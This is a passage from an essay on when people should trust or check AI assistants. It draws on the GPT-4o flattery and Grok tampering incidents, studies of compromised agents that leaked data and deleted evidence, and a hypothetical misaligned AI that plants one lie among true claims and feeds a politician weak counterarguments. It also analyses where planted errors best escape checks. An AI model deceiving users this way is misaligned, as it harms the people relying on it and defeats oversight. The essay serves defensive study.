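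VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread user reports that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI was also watching usage and feedback that weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". If that is right, a mildly misaligned system was available to a very large public for several days. Nobody had set out to exploit anyone's habits, and the episode doesn't show how many people followed the bad advice. But it does show that users' approval can fail to reveal a problem, since the people in the trial group liked the flattering model and their approval helped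 it get released.

### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Grok's maker, xAI, said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process. The company didn't name the person who made it.

When a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics, it gave them and then began discussing attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, describes X users noticing the same thing in unrelated conversations that day and sharing screenshots. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour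 stopped within a few hours, that many of the replies were deleted, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining what had happened. Reporters would have had much less to ask about if users had not shared those screenshots.

This case was easy to catch because the replies were off-topic and public, so people who had asked Grok nothing could read and compare them. One *New York Times* journalist wrote that he couldn't stop reading the reply page. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, each user would have seen a coherent, relevant answer with statistics. If the answers had also been in private chats, nobody could have seen the pattern.

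People noticed the changes quickly in both episodes, but subtler changes don't make the news. These two cases are therefore weak evidence that users usually notice such changes quickly.

### One false claim among many true ones

The LessWrong essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes what a more capable system might do. In its hypothetical example, a busy politician uses an AI system that has often been right about surprising things. The politician once dismissed the system's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the system warns that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician.

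The accusation is false but seems well supported. The chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away. A think tank's report makes the adviser's record look bad, and constituents' emails demand action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. Most of this material traces back to the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

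The essay mainly argues that AI persuasion will probably look more like an ordinary working day than like the sales pitch people imagine and guard against. A politician who has benefited from believing the system and suffered from ignoring it has an incentive to believe its next claim, whatever it is. If that claim is a surprising lie, it resembles many earlier claims that were surprising but true. The system may not even need to lie if it can choose which evidence the politician sees. And a politician who verifies everything will fall behind rivals who don't.

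Suppose Graham's assistant makes 500 recommendations in a year and one of them is a planted lie. If he checks 25 at random, he has a 5 per cent chance of checking the lie. If he checks only the large bills and the assistant has learned this, it can put the lie in a small bill, leaving him no chance of checking it.

The essay's argument depends on strong assumptions: that AI systems outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, that they are trying to deceive, and that nobody has put safeguards in place. The essay limits its conclusion to persuading people of "slightly crazy" claims and does not extend it to claims like 1 + 1 = 3. It supports its central story with a plausible description but does not test it.

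The story also doesn't always involve habit. In one version, the politician makes a fresh judgement, weighing the evidence and remembering times when the AI was wrong, and still decides to trust the adviser with the best record. Habitual deference matters in the other version, which is more common according to the essay, where it never occurs to the politician to question the claim.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests why people might not think to check. Maynard uses a psychological theory that listeners constantly monitor what they hear for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation or an obvious motive, and provisionally accept it if they find none. Fluent speech on a hard subject usually means that a person has thought about it, and patient help usually takes effort. A language model produces both with almost no effort. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals"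 because the model really is fluent and helpful, but this is much weaker evidence of its knowledge or motives than it would be in a person.

Maynard's hypothesis would fit the finding by Landes and colleagues that people follow advice if it has no obvious faults, but it is still a hypothesis, and it expressly excludes deliberate manipulation. Applying it to a compromised assistant requires a further assumption, though a small one, since the assistant would be just as fluent and patient after someone set it to manipulate users. Maynard also points out that people learn much of their scepticism, as they learned to discount advertisements, so users may become harder to fool with time.

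### What people notice when an agent is compromised

Security specialists call this kind of attack "human-agent trust exploitation." In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) list it among the ten main risks of AI agents and describe it as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. They present the whole list as a response to real events, but they name an example incident for only six of the ten categories, and this isn't one of them.

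In an experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed realistic tasks with AI agents that the researchers had compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, handling email or booking travel. One agent inflated the price of a travel option to favour a competitor. Another sent out private information and deleted the evidence.

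Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants said they often checked AI output. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6 per cent said yes or were unsure, compared with 20 per cent of those who had a reminder beside every reply and 25 per cent of those who got an alert that interrupted the task. Only 2.7 per cent could describe what had gone wrong.

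People knew which tasks were dangerous. They rated the consequences of a tampered medical report 4.33 out of 5 for severity, but noticed only 7.3 per cent of those attacks.

The 8.6 per cent may be too high, since some people would probably answer "unsure" about an honest agent. It may also be too low for real life, where a wrong price can turn up on a bank statement weeks later. The paper gives two conflicting sets of sizes for the three warning groups, so the comparison between warnings is rough. Li and colleagues also emphasise an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed less than other people. With only the general warning, 6.8 per cent of 69 professionals noticed, compared with 9.6 per cent of 114 others. Those are about 5 and 11 people, too few to show that expertise does harm, but the result gives no sign that expertise helps.

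These results show that people often miss what a compromised agent does, but not that habit is the reason, because participants had used these particular agents for only a few minutes and had work to finish. The GPT-4o and Grok cases show that a widely used assistant can change overnight. The claim that a year of good service would make Graham easier to deceive is an inference from these results, the research on automation and the approval figures from Claude Code. The claim that a misaligned system would find and exploit such a habit on its own is a further inference, which none of these studies tested.

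### How many people have to notice

Graham doesn't have to catch everything himself. If his assistant gives the same bad advice to many people, one of them may notice and report it, and the developer can then fix it for everyone. Suppose that *n* people receive the advice and that each, independently of the others, notices and reports it with probability *q*. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

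1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each person notices and reports | 20 people receive the advice | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If harmful advice reaches 10,000 people, a report is nearly certain even if only one user in 1,000 would notice and report it, so having more careful users adds almost nothing to the chance of detection. If the advice reaches only 20 people, the chance of a report is 2 per cent at that rate, but 64 per cent if one user in 20 would notice and report it. Vigilance therefore matters most against targeted harm, such as a fraud aimed at a few officials or at one company's accounts staff.

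The GPT-4o and Grok episodes belong at the far right of the table. OpenAI and xAI had so many users that they could expect complaints about a conspicuous fault even if most people were careless. We can infer little from these quick discoveries about what would happen to 20 people who were each told something different.

Careful users help somewhat against a mass attack by shortening it. If the bad advice goes out to one person after another, the first report comes after an average of 1,000 people when *q* is 1 in 1,000, but after only 20 when *q* is 1 in 20. Most of the 980 people in between would be harmed because nobody had checked the advice earlier.

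A single report may also not prompt an investigation, because developers receive many complaints and most have nothing to do with sabotage. If a developer investigates only after two matching reports, the chance of detection among 20 people falls from 64 per cent to 26 per cent, while detection among 10,000 people remains nearly certain at any of these rates.

Nobody has measured *q* for a real assistant. The 8.6 per cent from Li's experiment is not a good substitute, because the participants were answering a direct question. Graham might notice the extra £9 a month and switch back to his old tariff without ever reporting it, which would protect him but no other users.

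### Checking with the same assistant

The formula assumes that people's checks fail independently, which is false if everyone checks in the same place. Suppose one person in 20 would look at an independent source, notice the bad advice and report it. If nine in ten of those people instead ask the assistant whether it is sure, and it defends its answer convincingly, *q* falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, and the chance of a report among 20 people falls from 64 to about 10 per cent. If all of them ask the assistant, *q* is zero and nobody reports the advice, however many users there are.

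The same can happen less visibly when two apps with different names run on one model, or when a web page that seems to confirm the advice was written with that model. In the LessWrong essay, half a dozen sources agree that the adviser is disloyal, but they all lead back to one system. Graham's bank statement is a better check because the assistant doesn't write it.

Having another company's assistant check the advice would be a partial remedy. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested whether language models could recognise assistants that the researchers had instructed to steer people towards bad decisions. When asked for a yes or no, the models missed 73 per cent of the malicious assistants on average, though they almost never flagged an honest one. When they instead gave a score from 0 to 10, with a low threshold for suspicion,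 they missed 20 per cent. They did best on financial decisions, perhaps because misleading investment claims and pressure to act are easier to recognise there.

The models are old and the "users" were simulated by language models, so the exact rates won't carry over to people using current assistants. But if a second model missed one malicious assistant in five in real use, it would still do far better than the people in Li's experiment. A second model helps only if somebody consults it and it isn't compromised in the same way. According to the LessWrong essay, a user who sees two trusted systems disagree may side with the one they prefer or dismiss the disagreement as a glitch.

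### Could a capable system fool careful users too?

If a system can deceive anyone, its users' bad habits make little difference. Some evidence supports this worry. For example, a secretly instructed model often misled physicians. In Li's experiment, three-quarters of the people noticed nothing, even when an alert interrupted their work.

But a user who rings the electricity company can check a claim without having to outwit the system. To fool that user, the system would have to corrupt a second source as well as write convincingly. The essay's politician is in trouble largely because the AI has reached the staff, the think tank and the inbox. Most attackers who hijack one household's assistant won't have that reach.

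Pi and colleagues found that their simulated users tended to reject assistants that openly opposed their goals, but more often accepted those that did so subtly. When the assistant could plan its approach and had an extra turn of conversation, the simulated users accepted its recommendation in 36 per cent of scenarios, compared with 15 per cent without the extra turn. If real people are similar, an assistant within a certain range of skill can deceive users who only glance at its advice, but not those who check other sources. Users' habits matter a great deal within that range, whereas almost everyone would see through a less skilled assistant and almost nobody would see through a far more skilled one. If a system could control every source its users might consult, protecting them would require defences that don't depend on users at all.

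### Agents that don't ask

Assistants increasingly act without asking first. Claude Code, for example, now runs an automatic check in place of most permission requests. If users aren't asked for approval, it may seem irrelevant whether they would give it too easily. The email agent in Li's experiment sent the private information without asking, so even a user who reviewed every approval request carefully would not have stopped it.

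OWASP's taxonomy lists "overwhelming human in the loop" as a threat, in which attackers exploit the limits of the people who review an agent's decisions. This is a good reason not to rely on approval buttons for safety. OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions and keeping human attention for high-risk anomalies.

Users of such agents still make decisions, but fewer and larger ones. Graham might give his assistant access to his bank account once, with a monthly limit, and never think about it again. If he grants that access out of habit, that one decision can do more damage than a hundred careless approvals of small requests. He is also still the person most likely to see the consequences, on a statement or in a puzzled reply from a friend. The automatic check can fail too, and an attacker who gets past it will have a much easier time if nobody reads the record of what the agent did.

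User habits matter less for actions an agent takes in seconds, where an automatic check or a spending limit is a better defence. They still matter for the permissions people grant, the advice they carry out themselves, and harm that builds up slowly.

### Does exposure destroy trust?

Grok's history doesn't fit well with the idea that a single scandal would make people suspicious enough to stop trusting a system. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February 2025, before the South African episode in May. In July, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported another outbreak of offensive replies. Then in January 2026, according to the LessWrong essay, the US defence secretary announced that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network.

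An institution's decision to adopt a product isn't the same as a user's habit, and officials may have judged that the faults were fixed. Ordinary users may have become warier. In Li's experiment, people who reported bad experiences with AI rated their trust in it at 3.65 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.30 for the others, and said they checked its work more. Their average trust was still above the middle of the scale, and they were about as confident as the others that they could spot a problem. Because this compares different people, it can't show how much anyone's trust changed after a bad experience, but it suggests that trust fell somewhat rather than collapsed.

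Exposure also comes too late for anyone whose first bad instruction was to make a large bank transfer. It requires someone to notice and report the bad advice. If an attacker picks 20 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, there is a 98 per cent chance that none of them will.

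## When is it right to defer to an assistant?

Someone might turn Graham's assistant against him, which gives him reason to check some of what it does, but not everything. If he verified every bill, dose and date himself, he would be redoing the assistant's work, and often doing it worse. Sometimes he should take its word. Philosophers disagree about when, and about whether moral questions are an exception.

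### The case for taking an expert's word

If a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest, in random order, people asked to predict each flash tend to pick green about 75 per cent of the time, which makes them right on 62.5 per cent of flashes (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats pick green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes how the philosopher Linda Zagzebski uses this finding to support the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "track record argument". The argument is that if an adviser is right more often than you are, you would do best never to overrule it, because you match its record whenever you follow its advice and fall back on your own worse record whenever you don't.

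Suppose Graham's assistant is right 98 per cent of the time about whether a bill is correct, Graham is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 12 per cent of the time. In those cases the assistant will be right 84 per cent of the time, so Graham will usually be wrong if he sticks with his own answer.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski argues that if I recognise someone as an authority, the fact that they believe something gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. Philosophers call this preemption. The reason also doesn't depend on what the belief is, so if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski compares preemption to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority and is late for work still knows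 it, but leaves it out of the decision to stop.

For Zagzebski, I may defer only if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out myself, so habit alone does not justify deference. (She also allows a version that tests whether the belief would survive my own reflection.) Graham made that judgement in the spring, after comparing forty summaries with forty bills, but he had stopped making it by December.

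### Replacing reasons or weighing them

Zagzebski accepts that a patient may refuse when a doctor with an excellent record prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, because the patient can be surer that the dose is absurd than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey replies that the patient can recognise the absurdity only by using the reasons that preemption sets aside. Members of a cult may also conscientiously judge that their leader knows best, because the cult has shaped the beliefs behind that judgment. And people who reject an authority have little evidence of their own, since they had no need to collect any while they deferred. Graham would be in this position if he sacked his assistant and then had to choose an electricity tariff.

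Lackey argues that we should treat experts as advisers, much as jurors treat expert witnesses. We should count an expert's word as evidence, sometimes overwhelming evidence, but weigh it with everything else we know. Lackey also argues that someone who followed an authority except when its claim was highly doubtful would do better than someone who always followed it.

That is true only if the person's doubts are reliable. In the bill example, Graham's disagreements with the assistant were mistaken 84 per cent of the time, and the ones he felt strongly about might have been no more accurate. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends the view that laypeople should not rely on their own reasons about a subject once an expert has spoken on it. But when Graham reads that taking ibuprofen with his blood thinner can cause serious bleeding, he has a second source that is better than both the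 assistant's knowledge of pharmacology and his own.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI and sides with weighing. Lange would have users defer by default to an AI system with a demonstrated advantage over them, but withhold or revisit that deference if:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there are signs of bias or recurring errors;
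- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

Usually none of the four conditions holds, so the user defers, as they would under Zagzebski's theory. But Lange's user has to stay alert for exceptions. Lange thinks this would help experts keep their skills, which is plausible for a radiologist who reads scans all day. It is less plausible for Graham, who approves payments while cooking and so could satisfy the theory in principle but never notice an exception. Lange concedes that few current systems deserve this default, partly because they would need continuing checks on their reliability and a way for users to tell when an exception applies, neither of which better models alone would provide.

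A good record also doesn't guarantee that an expert will act in the interests of the people who trust them. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey raises the case of competent experts who use their standing to prey on those people. Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, discusses Lackey's main example, Larry Nassar, a trained physician who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women, many of them his patients. Jäger argues that such experts are not genuine authorities, because an authority must reliably use its abilities to help the people who rely on it, and these experts deceive them. By this standard, an assistant stops being an authority the moment an attacker takes control of it, even if it knows as much as it did the day before, and Graham would have no way of knowing that this had happened.

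### Moral advice

Nobody thinks less of a visitor to New York who relies on Google Maps. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions just as readily. Many philosophers think there would be something wrong with using it, even if its answers were right. *A plea for moral deference* lists words they have used to describe moral deference, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

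Suppose Graham asks an assistant whether he should tell his sister that her son has been borrowing money from him. The assistant rightly recommends telling her, and he does, without any idea why it is right. Going by Boey's summary of her argument, the philosopher Alison Hills would say that Graham deserves no moral credit, because he doesn't understand what makes the act right. She would also say that his belief is cut off from the rest of his thoughts, feelings and decisions, which reflects a lack of good character. Similarly, according to the blog post *Okay Google, should I punch my friend?* (2019), Howell thinks that moral deference either indicates a lack of virtue or makes virtue harder to acquire.

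These objections would apply even if the assistant were never wrong. They don't seem to apply to electricity bills, because not understanding standing charges doesn't make Graham a worse person.

*A Defense Of Moral Deference* (Enoch, 2014) argues, by contrast, that if Graham has good reason to think someone else is more likely to get a moral question right but follows his own opinion anyway, he is being reckless with other people's interests. His sister and nephew will bear the consequences of his mistake, and they may not care whether he reached the right answer virtuously. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa's related point that people who suspect they are biased can't always fix it by thinking harder, because the bias may affect the further thinking too.

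Enoch's argument is persuasive for a single decision, especially an urgent one in which others bear the risk, but Hills and Howell are more persuasive about habits. Deferring once does little to anyone's character, but someone who asks an assistant about every quarrel for ten years gets very little practice at seeing what matters in a quarrel.

Enoch's argument also works only if the assistant is the better judge, which is hard to establish. Lackey cites Sarah McGrath's observation that we have no independent, uncontroversial check on who gets moral questions right. Graham can check a summary of a bill against the bill itself, but he has no similar way to check advice about his sister. In the laptop experiments, a bad record barely reduced the influence of an assistant's advice, so people may not give much weight to an assistant's record anyway. Graham's best option is to ask for the reasons.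 If the assistant points out that his sister is about to guarantee her son's mortgage, he can see for himself why she needs to know, and he is no longer deferring.

### When a check is worth making

For bills and other practical matters, a simple rule covers most cases. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the mistake, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of checking. A check saves *L* only if there is a mistake and the check catches it, so it is worth making when

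*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the assistant renews Graham's home insurance. It gets 2 per cent of renewals wrong, and each mistake costs him £500. Checking a renewal takes £4 worth of his time, and he would catch half of the mistakes. A check saves him 0.02 × 0.5 × £500 = £5 on average, so he should make it. If a better assistant gets only one renewal in 1,000 wrong, a check saves him 25p on average, so he should skip it. With these figures, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 1.6 per cent.

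So a sensible person checks a better assistant less, as is true of any reliable machine.

Even for honest mistakes, though, people can easily misapply the rule. *L* should include everything that follows from a mistake. A tariff that is £9 a month too expensive costs an extra £324 over three years. *d* also depends on practice, so skipping checks can make later ones less useful, even though each skip may be reasonable on its own. If Graham skips checks for a year and his chance of catching a mistake drops from 0.5 to 0.3, a check on the original, less reliable assistant saves only £3 and is no longer worth making.

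### When someone chooses where the errors go

The rule treats *p* as a property of the assistant, like the failure rate of a light bulb. This is reasonable for accidental errors, but an adversary would put errors where *L* is large and nobody checks.

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 payments for Graham in a year, 980 worth £10 each and 20 worth £5,000 each. One payment goes to the wrong account, whether by accident or because of an attack, and Graham loses all of it unless he catches the mistake. As before, a check costs £4 and catches half of all mistakes.

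| Average saving from one check | £10 payment | £5,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| The error falls on any payment at random | 0.5p | £2.50 |
| An attacker puts the error on a large payment | nothing | £125 |

If Graham goes by the overall error rate, he will check nothing, because even checking a large payment appears to cost more than it saves. An accidental error then costs him about £110 on average, and a planted one costs £5,000. He can't protect himself by waiting for the error rate to rise, because an attacker needs to plant only one error.

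Graham would do better to check by stakes, looking at all 20 large payments however good the assistant's record is. This costs £80 a year. It saves him about £50 a year on accidents, and a further £2,500 on average if there is an attack. The checks are therefore worthwhile if the chance of an attack in a given year is more than about 1.2 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance for a household assistant, and Graham could reasonably decide that it is lower. The case for checking is much clearer in a company's accounts department, where checking a £50,000 payment saves an average of £25 from accidents alone.

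An attacker who knew about this policy would target the small payments. But each is worth only £10, so the attacker would have to divert many of them. If Graham also checked one small payment in 20 at random and the attacker diverted 100, Graham would have about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one.

Checking according to the stakes has two weaknesses. A check that catches only half of mistakes still leaves Graham with an average loss of £2,500 when someone attacks a large payment, so the biggest decisions call for a better check, such as ringing the company, rather than another look at the screen. He also has to know which decisions are big. A compromised assistant could describe a large commitment as a small one, so he should get the size from something the assistant doesn't write, such as a bank alert for every payment over £300.

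Track records still help people choose between assistants, and for small decisions they are a good enough guide to how much to check.

### What too little reliance costs

People also do harm when they overrule good advice, but that harm is less likely to end up in an incident database. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI when the AI was better alone, but beat both when the person was better alone.

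One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 73 per cent, so people lost four points by wrongly overruling the AI. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is compatible with the track record argument, because Zagzebski never asked anyone to defer to an adviser less reliable than themselves.

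Since these experiments were run, AI systems have become better than most of their users at many more tasks, so the hotel reviews are probably the better guide to what happens when people overrule them today. The Swedish mammography trial is a newer example of what doctors can gain from working with AI.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the firm labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI. The researchers can't say how much of the increase AI caused, but they put its effect between a 1.5-fold and a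 2.09-fold rise. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly.

Over the same period, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The firm checked less and produced more without having more to undo, which seems to favor deference. But reversals are a crude measure. They don't count code that will be hard to maintain or defects that nobody has found yet, such as a back door planted by a saboteur. He and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a loss of quality.

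The drop in human review may be due more to reviewers' workload than to trust. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review. The firm's volume of changes had tripled, but its pool of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. In terms of the rule, *c* rose because reviewers' time became scarcer.

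*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar but weaker pattern in open-source projects from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of it. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very prolific contributors may account for most of it.

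### What if users would rather defer?

Graham is an adult, and he got an assistant so that he could stop reading electricity bills. If it keeps making him read them, the developer is putting its idea of how he should live ahead of his own. This is a good objection when Graham understands the risk and will bear the loss himself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows for the objection by permitting reliance that the user would endorse on reflection.

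The case for letting a user defer is weaker when other people bear the loss, for example if the assistant sends out his sister's address or he uses it to pay his employer's suppliers. It is also weaker when he doesn't understand the risk, perhaps because he has never thought about attacks, and telling him about it isn't paternalistic. Holding him to his own rules isn't very paternalistic either. If he decides in January that he always wants to check medicines and payments over £500, an assistant that stops him from skipping a check in December is doing what he asked.

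Developers also have a commercial worry that users will leave a demanding assistant for a compliant one. The small group of users who tried OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o in testing seemed to like it. Suppose one assistant introduces checks that halve the harm from bad advice, and 60 per cent of its users move to a rival without them. If the rival is as risky as the first assistant was before the checks, total harm still falls by 20 per cent. If the rival is twice as risky, total harm rises by 40 per cent. So a developer can do harm by being too strict, even if every check works. The 60 per cent figure is invented, and an assistant that interrupted its users for 20 payments in 1,000 would probably lose far fewer of them than one that interrupted them for every payment.

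Competition also pushes people who use AI to defer to it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) argues that as systems improve, it becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" to avoid deferring to them on more and more decisions. If the software firm had insisted that a person read every change closely, it would have needed many more reviewers or produced much less, and a less careful competitor could have overtaken it. Graham is under less pressure because paying bills isn't competitive.

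Redwood Research is mainly concerned with AI developers, who may eventually hand over to AI systems virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing risks and setting strategy. It thinks that rushing this handover would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be much better. It wants developers to test how systems behave on work that is hard to check, and expects them to start by deferring on some tasks while keeping control of others. It would also keep people in charge of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

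The argument from competition is a convincing reason not to check everything, but a much weaker reason not to check a few large decisions, since that takes little time. Redwood Research also mostly assumes, for the purposes of its proposal, that developers have separately dealt with AI systems that scheme against them and with people who tamper with training or hijack the systems later. Graham can't assume that about his assistant, and deferring to a scheming or compromised assistant could do him the most harm.

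## Which interface designs make people check more?

Graham might want an app that holds him to his own rules about what to check, or one that makes checking easier. Designers have tried asking users for their own answer first, showing the machine's reasons and uncertainty, giving hints instead of answers, and displaying warnings. Nearly all the experiments on these designs used machines whose errors weren't deliberate, so a design that did well may still fail against a misaligned or compromised assistant.

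### Does the design survive a compromised assistant?

An assistant might end its advice about ibuprofen with "I may be wrong, so please check the leaflet". This reminder is useful, but because the assistant writes it, an attacker who can change what the assistant recommends can usually also remove the reminder.

The app around the assistant could instead display the leaflet's list of interactions beside every recommendation about medicines. The attacker would then have to tamper with the app too, which is harder, though the tampered LiteLLM component shows it can happen. A bank alert is safer than this because it comes from another company. An attack on software also can't erase what Graham knows about blood thinners, though he may forget it.

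A safeguard that depends on the model behaving well could even leave people worse off after an attack, if they have learned to treat the absence of a warning as an all-clear. The officers of the Royal Majesty took the absence of a loud alarm to mean that all was well. Such safeguards don't protect anyone from a compromised assistant, but they are still worth having because most errors aren't deliberate.

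### Asking for the user's answer first

Cognitive forcing is the use of interface features that make users think before they accept advice. The best-known experiment on it, Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), predates today's assistants. It analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it, depending on the design.

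| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no AI to follow | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy over all meals barely changed, so forcing probably made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 per cent with forcing. This gap could easily be chance, but if it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

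This experiment only partly supports forcing's reputation for being unpopular. People found the forcing designs more complex, but they were only slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 out of 5 compared with 3.78), and that difference was not statistically significant. People who liked a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. This is a bigger problem for developers, because a company that chose its interface by user ratings could end up with the one where users catch the fewest mistakes.

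Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on interfaces that detect manipulation by an AI, cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on the kind of work people now give to assistants. They had 214 people review plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, some with planted errors. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

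According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the group that answered them accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than only one other group, the "what if" group. No forcing design did significantly better than asking nothing. The raw figures rank the assumptions group first for accuracy, but the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, ranks it last. The model also reverses the ranking of the tasks, so perhaps someone coded the outcome backwards. Users found the "what if" questions more helpful, although that group accepted flawed drafts most often.

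Asking Graham for his own answer first would still work if the assistant were compromised, as long as a separate app controlled what appeared and when. The questions about assumptions might not, because GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the plans. A compromised model could ask about harmless assumptions and leave out the one that mattered. The "what if" questions came from fixed templates, which a model can't rewrite. Neither experiment tested deliberate deception, and *AI Watchdog* reports no known earlier test of cognitive forcing against manipulative tactics in a longer conversation.

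### When explanations help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested whether people notice bad reasons when an AI explains its suggestions, using models much weaker than today's. People judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's suggestion and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation.

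The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, which helped when it was right but hurt on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people with explanations did somewhat better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because many of its mistakes there were obvious.

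Bansal and colleagues also tested a version that gave arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the suggestions the AI was unsure of, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, because after rejecting a wrong answer they still had to find the correct one. Vicente and Matute report that the large analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

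In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the results are disappointing because people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain, and most explanations don't make checking easier. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80 per cent of the time, and for some people it also highlighted a path to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

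The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, which are easy to solve without help, and no clear difference in medium-sized ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across, it reduced overreliance, because following a line is much quicker than searching for a route. A written list of moves, such as "left, up, right", gave the same information but didn't help, since it took too much effort to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the AI's wrong answers, though only 15 people saw that version.

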